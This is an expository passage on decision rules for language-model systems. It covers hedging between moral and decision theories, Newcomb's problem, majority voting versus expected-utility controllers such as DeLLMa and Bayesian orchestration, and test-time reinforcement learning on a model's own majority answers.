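Even an arbitrary exchange rate prevents the loss, as long as it stays fixed. If one unit of value in theory 1 always counts as ten units in theory 2, the chooser goes up when the argument supports theory 1 and down when it supports theory 2. This policy is worth 4.55 according to theory 1 and 2.65 according to theory 2. That is a poor result by theory 2, but no other policy is better according to both theories. Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected moral value might be the best approach even if its recommendations are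 partly arbitrary. He also leaves open the possibility that rationality requires certainty in one moral theory.

The argument applies to a majority-voting program only if vote shares behave like credences, so that theories with 55% of the samples are right 55% of the time. We can't check this for moral theories because there is no answer key.

### Newcomb's problem

The same dispute arises over theories of rational choice. In *Newcomb's problem*, you can take a closed box alone or take both it and a clear box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a very reliable forecaster predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise it is empty.

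*Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome of an action by its probability given that you choose that action. It recommends one box, because taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action would cause. It recommends both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

Suppose 55% of samples follow the evidential theory and 45% the causal one, so the majority vote is to take one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $10,000 plus the contents of the clear box for taking both. Evidential samples therefore recommend one box as long as the clear box holds less than $980,000, while causal samples recommend both whatever it holds.

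| Clear box | Advantage of one box (evidential) | Advantage of both (causal) | Vote | Choice weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | One box | One box |
| $979,000 | $1,000 | $979,000 | One box | Both boxes |

The vote is 55 to 45 in both rows. The last column shows each advantage multiplied by the share of samples that follow the theory. In the second row, that gives $550 for taking one box and $440,550 for taking both.

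The 55–45 split is an illustration. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that models available in early 2026 tended to take one box. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 responses from 15 models to 64 Newcomb-type problems, and on average 84% of the responses supported the evidential choice. Even with 84% support for that choice, weighting by stakes would still favour taking both boxes in the second row.

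Models can give different reasons for taking one box. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a Qwen3 model appealed to evidential decision theory, while DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that its own behaviour was deterministic and therefore predictable. A vote over boxes counts these responses together, as My Favourite Option would.

The accuracy of voting on benchmarks also cannot support the result here. DTBench, a test of reasoning about such problems, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, but the research group Epoch AI reports that the choice between one box and two belongs to a separate set of 130 questions about models' attitudes.

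### Hedging between decision theories

MacAskill and Ord set aside uncertainty about decision theories, but MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, had already argued for weighing the stakes there too. He calls the rule *meta decision theory*. If $P(D_i)$ is the credence in decision theory $D_i$ and $V_i(A)$ is the expected value of action $A$ according to that theory, the chooser maximizes

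$$\sum_i P(D_i)\,V_i(A).$$

His main evidence is a pair of cases in which the evidential theory recommends taking one box and the causal theory recommends taking both. In the first, the closed box may hold a wish that would save a million children, and the clear box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes seems mad, since the most it can add is gum. In the second, the clear box holds a wish that is certain to save a million children, and the closed box may hold another such wish and some gum. Here, leaving the clear box behind seems mad. Someone who always followed the likelier theory would have to choose the same way in both cases, and so would a program that took a majority vote over samples split 55 to 45 between the theories.

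In the original problem, MacAskill puts the ratio of the stakes at about 99 to 1 in favour of one box, allowing for his own attitude to risk. A 2% credence in the evidential theory would then justify taking one box. People who mostly believe the causal theory could therefore sensibly take one box too, so the popularity of that choice is weak evidence for the evidential theory.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, add an argument about information. In their example, one box holds a dose of medicine that would save a life, another may hold ten doses, and for $5 you can read a book that proves which decision theory is correct. According to either theory, the book is a waste of money, since a follower of that theory could make the recommended choice without it. Yet with up to ten lives at stake, not buying it seems reckless. They also report an experiment in which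 people were more likely to take one box when the evidential theory had more at stake, though this doesn't show how people should choose.

The exchange-rate problem mostly disappears here, because the two decision theories use different probabilities but can take the value of each outcome from the same source, such as the chooser's own goals. A dollar or a life is then worth the same in both calculations, so the two advantages in the table can be compared directly. Gustafsson and Torpman's reason for ignoring the stakes is therefore much weaker for Newcomb's problem than for a conflict between moral theories.

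### Objections to hedging

People's judgements in the two cases with wishes might instead reflect doubt about the predictor. Even a slight suspicion that taking both boxes would somehow make the wish vanish would justify leaving the gum. MacAskill replies that his judgements stay the same if ten thousand children's lives replace the gum. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who first noticed that such judgements depend on the stakes, held that both decision theories have real force. He took the weights to measure this force, in which case they are not credences.

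A harder objection is that a chooser can also doubt meta decision theory, and then seems to need a third-level theory, then a fourth, and so on. MacAskill answers that the levels often converge on the same action, and that where they don't, there may be no fact about which action is most rational. He constructs a case in which the recommendation switches endlessly between two options from one level to the next. He also points out that stopping at the first level is no less arbitrary than stopping at the second, because ordinary decision theory already accounts for only some of a person's uncertainty.

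It is also unclear what kind of "ought" the rule involves. With moral theories, one can say that a person morally ought to do one thing but, given their doubts, rationally ought to do another. Decision theories are already about what a person rationally ought to do, so that distinction isn't available. MacAskill and colleagues consider it an open question whether people ought to hedge between decision theories. *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016), the published version of MacAskill's chapter, offers some motivation for the view that they should but doesn't try to establish it.

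Majority voting faces the same regress as weighing the stakes. Acting on the most common view is also a rule for handling disagreement between theories, and a chooser can doubt it just as easily.

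## Does the rule belong to the model or to the program around it?

Ordinary code counts the votes after the model has finished writing. A developer can replace the vote with another rule without retraining the model, and the same responses can then lead to a different action.

### One set of samples, three programs

Suppose a program asks a model ten times whether a batch of medicine is clean and how likely that is. Eight samples answer "clean" with a probability of 90%. The other two answer "contaminated" and give the batch a 40% chance of being clean. As before, releasing a contaminated batch costs 100, holding a clean one costs 5, and a review by a pharmacist who always finds the right answer costs 1. Three programs read the same ten responses:

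| Program | What it calculates | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Eight of ten samples answered "clean" | Release |
| Threshold rule that requires nine votes | Eight is fewer than nine | Hold |
| Expected-utility calculation | At an average probability of 80%, releasing loses 20, holding loses 4 and a review costs 1 | Ask the pharmacist |

The weights, prompt and responses are identical in the three rows. Changing the costs can also change the third program's action without any new samples. If a review cost 5, the program would hold the batch, and if releasing a contaminated batch cost only 1, the program would release it. The other two programs would act as before.

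The rule therefore belongs to the whole system, which includes the prompt, the sampling settings and the *scaffolding code* (the ordinary program that calls the model, processes its outputs and acts on them). Seeing such a system follow the majority or maximize expected utility is not enough to conclude that the model itself does so.

The decision still depends on the model's answers. If all ten samples had given a 99.5% chance that the batch was clean, all three programs would have released it. A model with more accurate estimates would help the third program most, since it is the only one that uses the probabilities.

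A model can also apply a decision rule within a single response if the prompt asks what to do. For example, GPT-5.4's triage recommendations followed the stated costs, and answers to Newcomb's problem often rely on a particular decision theory. But the code that combines the responses can override the rule the model applied. In the earlier case, 60 samples slightly favoured releasing the batch and 40 strongly favoured holding it. Each sample minimized its own expected loss, but the batch was still released because the code took a majority vote.

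The division between model and program is less clear when a model works as an agent and writes the voting script itself. The choice of rule is then one of the model's outputs, although another sample might have produced a different script.

### The case for a Bayesian controller

If developers have to choose a rule for the code anyway, they could choose expected utility. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the layer that directs models and tools should be Bayesian, meaning that it assigns probabilities to the unknowns that matter for the task, updates them as evidence arrives, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The language models can remain ordinary text predictors under this proposal.

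One reason is that a fully Bayesian language model is impractical. It would have to average its predictions over many possible settings of its weights, which takes a huge amount of computation. The averaging might not help much either, because in large networks it can give worse predictions than a single setting.

The paper also distinguishes uncertainty about words from uncertainty about the task. A model may give similar probabilities to two phrasings of an answer it is confident in, or write a fluent sentence with near-certainty at every token while the claim is doubtful. Models don't reliably update as Bayes' rule requires. The paper cites tests in which their predictions violated conditions that Bayesian predictions should meet, such as not depending on the order of the data when the order carries no information.

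In the paper's first example, the controller oversees several agents that write and check a computer program. It tracks one unknown, $y$, which is whether the code will pass its tests. When agent $i$ sends message $z_t$, the controller updates its belief $r$:

$$r_t(y) \propto r_{t-1}(y)\,p_i(z_t\mid y)^{\alpha_i}.$$

Here $p_i(z_t\mid y)$ is the probability that the agent sends that message, given whether the code is good or bad. The controller learns these probabilities from past tasks with known outcomes. The exponent $\alpha_i$ reduces the weight of unreliable or repetitive sources.

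Suppose a reviewing agent approves 80% of good programs and 20% of bad ones, and the controller starts with a 50% belief that a program is good. One approval multiplies the odds by four and raises the belief to 80%. Three approvals would raise it to 98.5% if the controller treated them as independent. If the second and third merely repeat the first, the belief should stay at 80%. Papamarkou and colleagues therefore treat repeated prompts to one model as correlated evidence and recommend cautious updates. The controller can keep the belief at 80% by raising each approval's factor of four to the power 1/3, whereas a majority vote has no such exponent to adjust.

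The controller also decides when to stop querying. It makes another query only if the expected improvement exceeds the price. Suppose the medicine batch has an 80% chance of being clean and no pharmacist is available, so the best action is to hold it, at an expected loss of 4. A test that approves 80% of clean batches and 20% of contaminated ones is worth nothing, because the program would hold the batch whatever the result. A test that is right 99% of the time would reduce the expected loss to 0.24, so it is worth up to 3.76.

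### Objections to the controller

Some researchers would rather make the language models themselves Bayesian. Papamarkou and colleagues, who discuss this as one of three opposing views, reply that even a perfectly Bayesian model would leave open how bad a mistake would be and whether another query is worth making, so the system would still need a decision layer.

Others think good prompts and fixed workflows are enough. The paper largely agrees for short or low-stakes tasks, and acknowledges limited evidence that the lack of an explicit probabilistic layer limits current systems. It predicts that this layer will matter more as tasks get longer, systems use more tools and errors become more serious.

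A third group prefers methods that need no explicit beliefs, such as reinforcement learning or planning for the worst case. Papamarkou and colleagues answer that explicit beliefs are most useful when a system must decide whether the risk justifies gathering more information, or when to call a human expert.

The hardest practical problem is estimating the term $p_i(z_t\mid y)$, which requires judging what a page of free text from an agent implies about the outcome. The estimate can go wrong when the tasks change. The paper proposes regular recalibration but presents no experiments, and it describes its examples as starting points rather than finished systems. Its argument shows that the controller is a sensible place for a decision rule, but experiments are needed to find out whether a Bayesian controller would beat a vote in practice.

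### How DeLLMa replaces the vote

In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had already built a system that calculates expected utility outside the model, and compared it with majority voting. A user gives the system a goal, a list of options and some background. For example, a farmer might want to earn as much as possible next year by growing one of several fruits. The system then works in four steps.

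1. **List the unknowns.** The model names factors that could affect the goal, such as the climate or the price of avocados, and a few possible values for each. One value for every factor makes up a *state*.
2. **Forecast them.** The model labels each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the labels to probabilities and draws states at random, treating the factors as independent.
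3. **Elicit utilities.** The program pairs the drawn states with the options, and the model ranks these pairs in batches of 32. One pair might be planting apples in a year of continued drought. The program then finds a utility for each pair that best explains the rankings.
4. **Maximize.** The program averages the utilities for each option and returns the option with the highest average.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a pair with utility $u_i$ ranks above one with utility $u_j$ with probability

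$$\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}.$$

A pair therefore gets a much higher utility than another if it nearly always ranks above the other, and a slightly higher utility if it does so only slightly more than half the time.

This method has a weakness when an outcome is disastrous, because a ranking doesn't record how much worse one outcome is than the next. In the earlier choice between a sure 3 and a gamble that pays 4 or nothing, the model would rank the outcomes 4, 3, 0. If the gamble's losing outcome were −1,000 instead of 0, the order would be the same. The utilities and the choice would also stay the same, unless the larger gap made the model's rankings more consistent.

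### The farming and stock tests

The farming test uses seven fruits and a US Department of Agriculture report from September 2021. Its 120 problems cover every possible combination of two or more fruits, and the correct answer to each is the fruit that had the highest revenue per acre the following year. The stock test has the same structure, with seven stocks and two years of monthly prices. The correct answer is the stock with the highest return in December 2023.

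Liu and colleagues report the majority-voting results only in a bar chart. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers, along with results for a newer model, GPT-4o, and for its own method, also called DecisionFlow. This method has the model list and weight the relevant features of each option, then adds up the scores.

| Method | GPT-4, farming | GPT-4, stocks | GPT-4o, farming | GPT-4o, stocks |
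|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 27.5% | 27.5% | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| Majority vote | 27.5% | 25.8% | 48.3% | 27.5% |
| DeLLMa, full rankings | 70.0% | 61.7% | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| DeLLMa, top choice of each batch only | 66.7% | 62.5% | 44.2% | 26.7% |
| DecisionFlow | 74.5% | 65.6% | 76.7% | 64.7% |

GPT-4's vote did slightly worse than a random choice from each menu, which would be right 30.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues used five samples per vote (Chen and colleagues describe three) and found that all five often agreed, even at much higher temperatures, so the vote mostly repeated the direct answer. In one example, GPT-4 chose grapefruit over apples on the assumption that a price raised by the previous year's extreme weather would last.

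With GPT-4, replacing the vote with DeLLMa more than doubled the score on both the farming and stock tests without changing the model's weights. With GPT-4o, the version of DeLLMa that uses full rankings did much worse than the vote on farming and only somewhat better on stocks. Chen and colleagues were testing a rival method, so they may not have tuned DeLLMa for the newer model. Even so, the gain clearly depends on more than an expected-utility formula in the code.

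The 120 problems also provide less evidence than 120 independent problems would. They all concern the same seven fruits in the same year, so a single ranking of revenues determines every correct answer. The best fruit appears on 63 menus, and the second best appears without it on another 31, so a method that recognized only those two would score at least 78%. The stock problems have the same weakness, because their correct answers all depend on one month.

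The scoring is also awkward for a test of expected utility. A choice counts as correct only if it turned out best, which is exact-match utility and favours picking the fruit most likely to be best. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the revenue from each choice with that of the best available fruit. DeLLMa's two main versions did better on this measure too, regardless of how many fruits were available.

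### What DeLLMa costs and where the gain comes from

For a farming problem with four options, the vote took five calls to GPT-4. DeLLMa took ten at its largest setting, with prompts about eight times as long in total. A smaller setting, with a quarter as many states per option, used three calls and twice as much text as the vote. The price was $0.09 to $0.37 per problem, compared with $0.21 for a single answer from o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024 that scored 33.3% on farming and 35.0% on stocks.

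The forecasts added little to GPT-4's score on farming. When Liu and colleagues gave every value of each factor the same probability, the score fell from 60.0% to 58.3% at the smaller setting, a difference of two problems out of 120. Claude 3's score fell more, from 40.8% to 32.5%. With GPT-4, most of the benefit apparently came from making the model compare specific outcomes rather than from weighting them by how likely they were.

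The utilities are hard to check. GPT-4's preferences between pairs of outcomes matched those of human annotators 68.4% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 67.0% of the time. The model therefore matched an annotator's preferences about as well as another person did, but neither can precisely show what a particular farmer wants. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), in an earlier version, also states that the method handles only a small number of separate options and states, which may rule out decisions that involve several steps.

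### Utility rules in 2026 systems

Decisions in several steps are the subject of *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its controller chooses repeatedly among answering, retrieving a document, calling a tool, verifying and stopping. Each action $a$ gets the score

$$U(a) = \text{gain} - \lambda_1\,\text{cost} - \lambda_2\,\text{uncertainty} - \lambda_3\,\text{redundancy},$$

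where the operator sets the three weights and the model itself estimates the gain and the uncertainty.

On 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, the controller did worse than ReAct, a standard method in which the model's output determines when to search again. The controller's average F1 score was 0.236, against 0.266 for ReAct, and it used more than twice as many tokens (1,294 against 547). The paper's headline saving of 10.6% is the difference between two versions of the controller, and the more efficient version still used twice as many tokens as ReAct.

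The model's estimates were probably part of the problem. Estimated gain had a correlation of only 0.15 with the final score, and uncertainty had 0.01. This controller lacks the calibration that Papamarkou and colleagues call for, so the result doesn't refute their proposal, but it shows that moving the decision from the model to the code can make a system worse when the numbers in the formula carry little information. An operator can at least see which term in the formula caused each action.

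A utility rule did better in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026), which is about free-text responses that a program can't simply count. For tutoring, a model writes 32 candidate replies to a student. A second model estimates the probability of each teaching strategy $\omega$ that a tutor might use at that point, and a third scores how well each reply $y$ would work under each strategy. The program returns the reply with the highest

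$$\sum_\omega u(y,\omega)\,p(\omega).$$

This rule is close to minimum Bayes risk, except that the program compares each reply with possible strategies instead of with the other replies. It raised the average quality score from 0.858 for a randomly drawn reply to 0.892. A more cautious rule, which picks the reply that does best under the least favourable plausible strategy, lowered the score to 0.809. The plausible strategies often included replying generically and giving away the solution, so the cautious rule favoured replies that suited those strategies. All the replies came from the same model, so the differences are due to the selection rule.

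As with DeLLMa, the probabilities may matter less than the judgements of quality. Daheim and Gurevych used the same approach to write reviews of scientific papers, where $\omega$ is the reviewer's score. The model that predicted the scores was right only about a third of the time. On one dataset, a version with access to human reviews was right 58.6% of the time, but the quality of the selected reviews did not change significantly. Much of the gain could come simply from having a judge pick a good response out of many.

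### Training a model on its own majority answers

So far, the rule has been part of the program's code. Developers can also build it into the model's weights by training the model to give the answer that would have won the vote.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model using its own majority votes instead of known correct answers. For each question, the program samples 64 responses from the model and takes a majority vote. A response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the winning answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded responses more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

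An idealized version shows the effect on a single question. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for moving away from the previous model. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer before a round of training, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives a new probability $p'$ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\tau}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose each round doubles the odds in this way, and answer A wins every vote:

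| | Answer A | Answer B | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After one round | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| After two rounds | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| After three rounds | 84% | 9% | 7% |

A single response now usually gives the answer that previously required a vote. The tendency to return the most common answer is now part of the model, so deleting the voting code won't remove it.

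Zuo and colleagues trained six models separately on each of four benchmarks and tested them on the same questions. Single-response accuracy rose by 5 to 27 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the most, rising from 12.9% to 40.2%. Changes were much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. Weaker models had less initial ability to build on. Mistral-Nemo, which the researchers tested only on mathematics, dropped from 0.8% to zero on the AIME.

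The trained models could even beat the majority vote of the original model. This can happen because a model uses the same weights for every question, so training on questions where the majority is right can improve its answers to others. The table above leaves out this effect because it treats each question separately. As the answers improve, the votes become more accurate and supply better rewards in later rounds. When Zuo and colleagues tracked one small model during training, both its single answers and its votes kept improving. Training on one benchmark also improved results on the others, which suggests that the models had learned more than a list of popular answers.

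Whether the accuracy of the votes caused these gains is less certain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which training helped even with spurious rewards, as well as warnings that models may have memorized benchmark questions.

### When the majority is wrong

If B is the correct answer in the table, three rounds of training cut the model's accuracy on that question from 35% to 9%. A vote without training would also have returned A, but the developer could have switched it off and recovered the 35% accuracy. After training, the developer could recover it only by restoring the old weights. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular false answer earns rewards and its vote share grows each round.

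As with an ordinary vote, drawing more samples doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues show that as the number of samples grows, the share of questions with wrong rewards approaches the share where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

Chance matters more here than in a single vote because an early result affects the later ones. At the original probabilities of 40% for A and 35% for B, B would lead A in about 30% of 64-sample votes. If that happened in the first round, doubling B's odds would raise its probability to 52%, and B would be the favourite from then on.

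Wang and colleagues train on pairs of responses instead of rewards, as does a related method called *self-consistency preference optimization*. In their version, training raises the probability of responses that match the majority relative to those that don't. Their improved method makes smaller changes when the vote is close, since another set of samples might have produced a different majority answer. This method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But it can't detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin, and they say that correcting such errors generally requires outside information.

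*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such information by checking answers with external tools before rewarding them. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) relies on the votes alone, but rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and otherwise uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the all-or-nothing reward, which gives a correct answer that comes a close second the same zero as a nonsensical one, even though their vote counts are clearly different.

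The reward also treats every mistake as equally bad, and training on it can disable safeguards elsewhere in the system. Suppose 80% of a model's samples call a batch clean, and a program releases batches only above the 95.2% cutoff from the medicine example. Three rounds of training that each double the odds would raise the share to 97%, and the program would release the batch although the laboratory results had not changed. A developer who trains a model this way would have to reset the cutoff using past batches with known outcomes.
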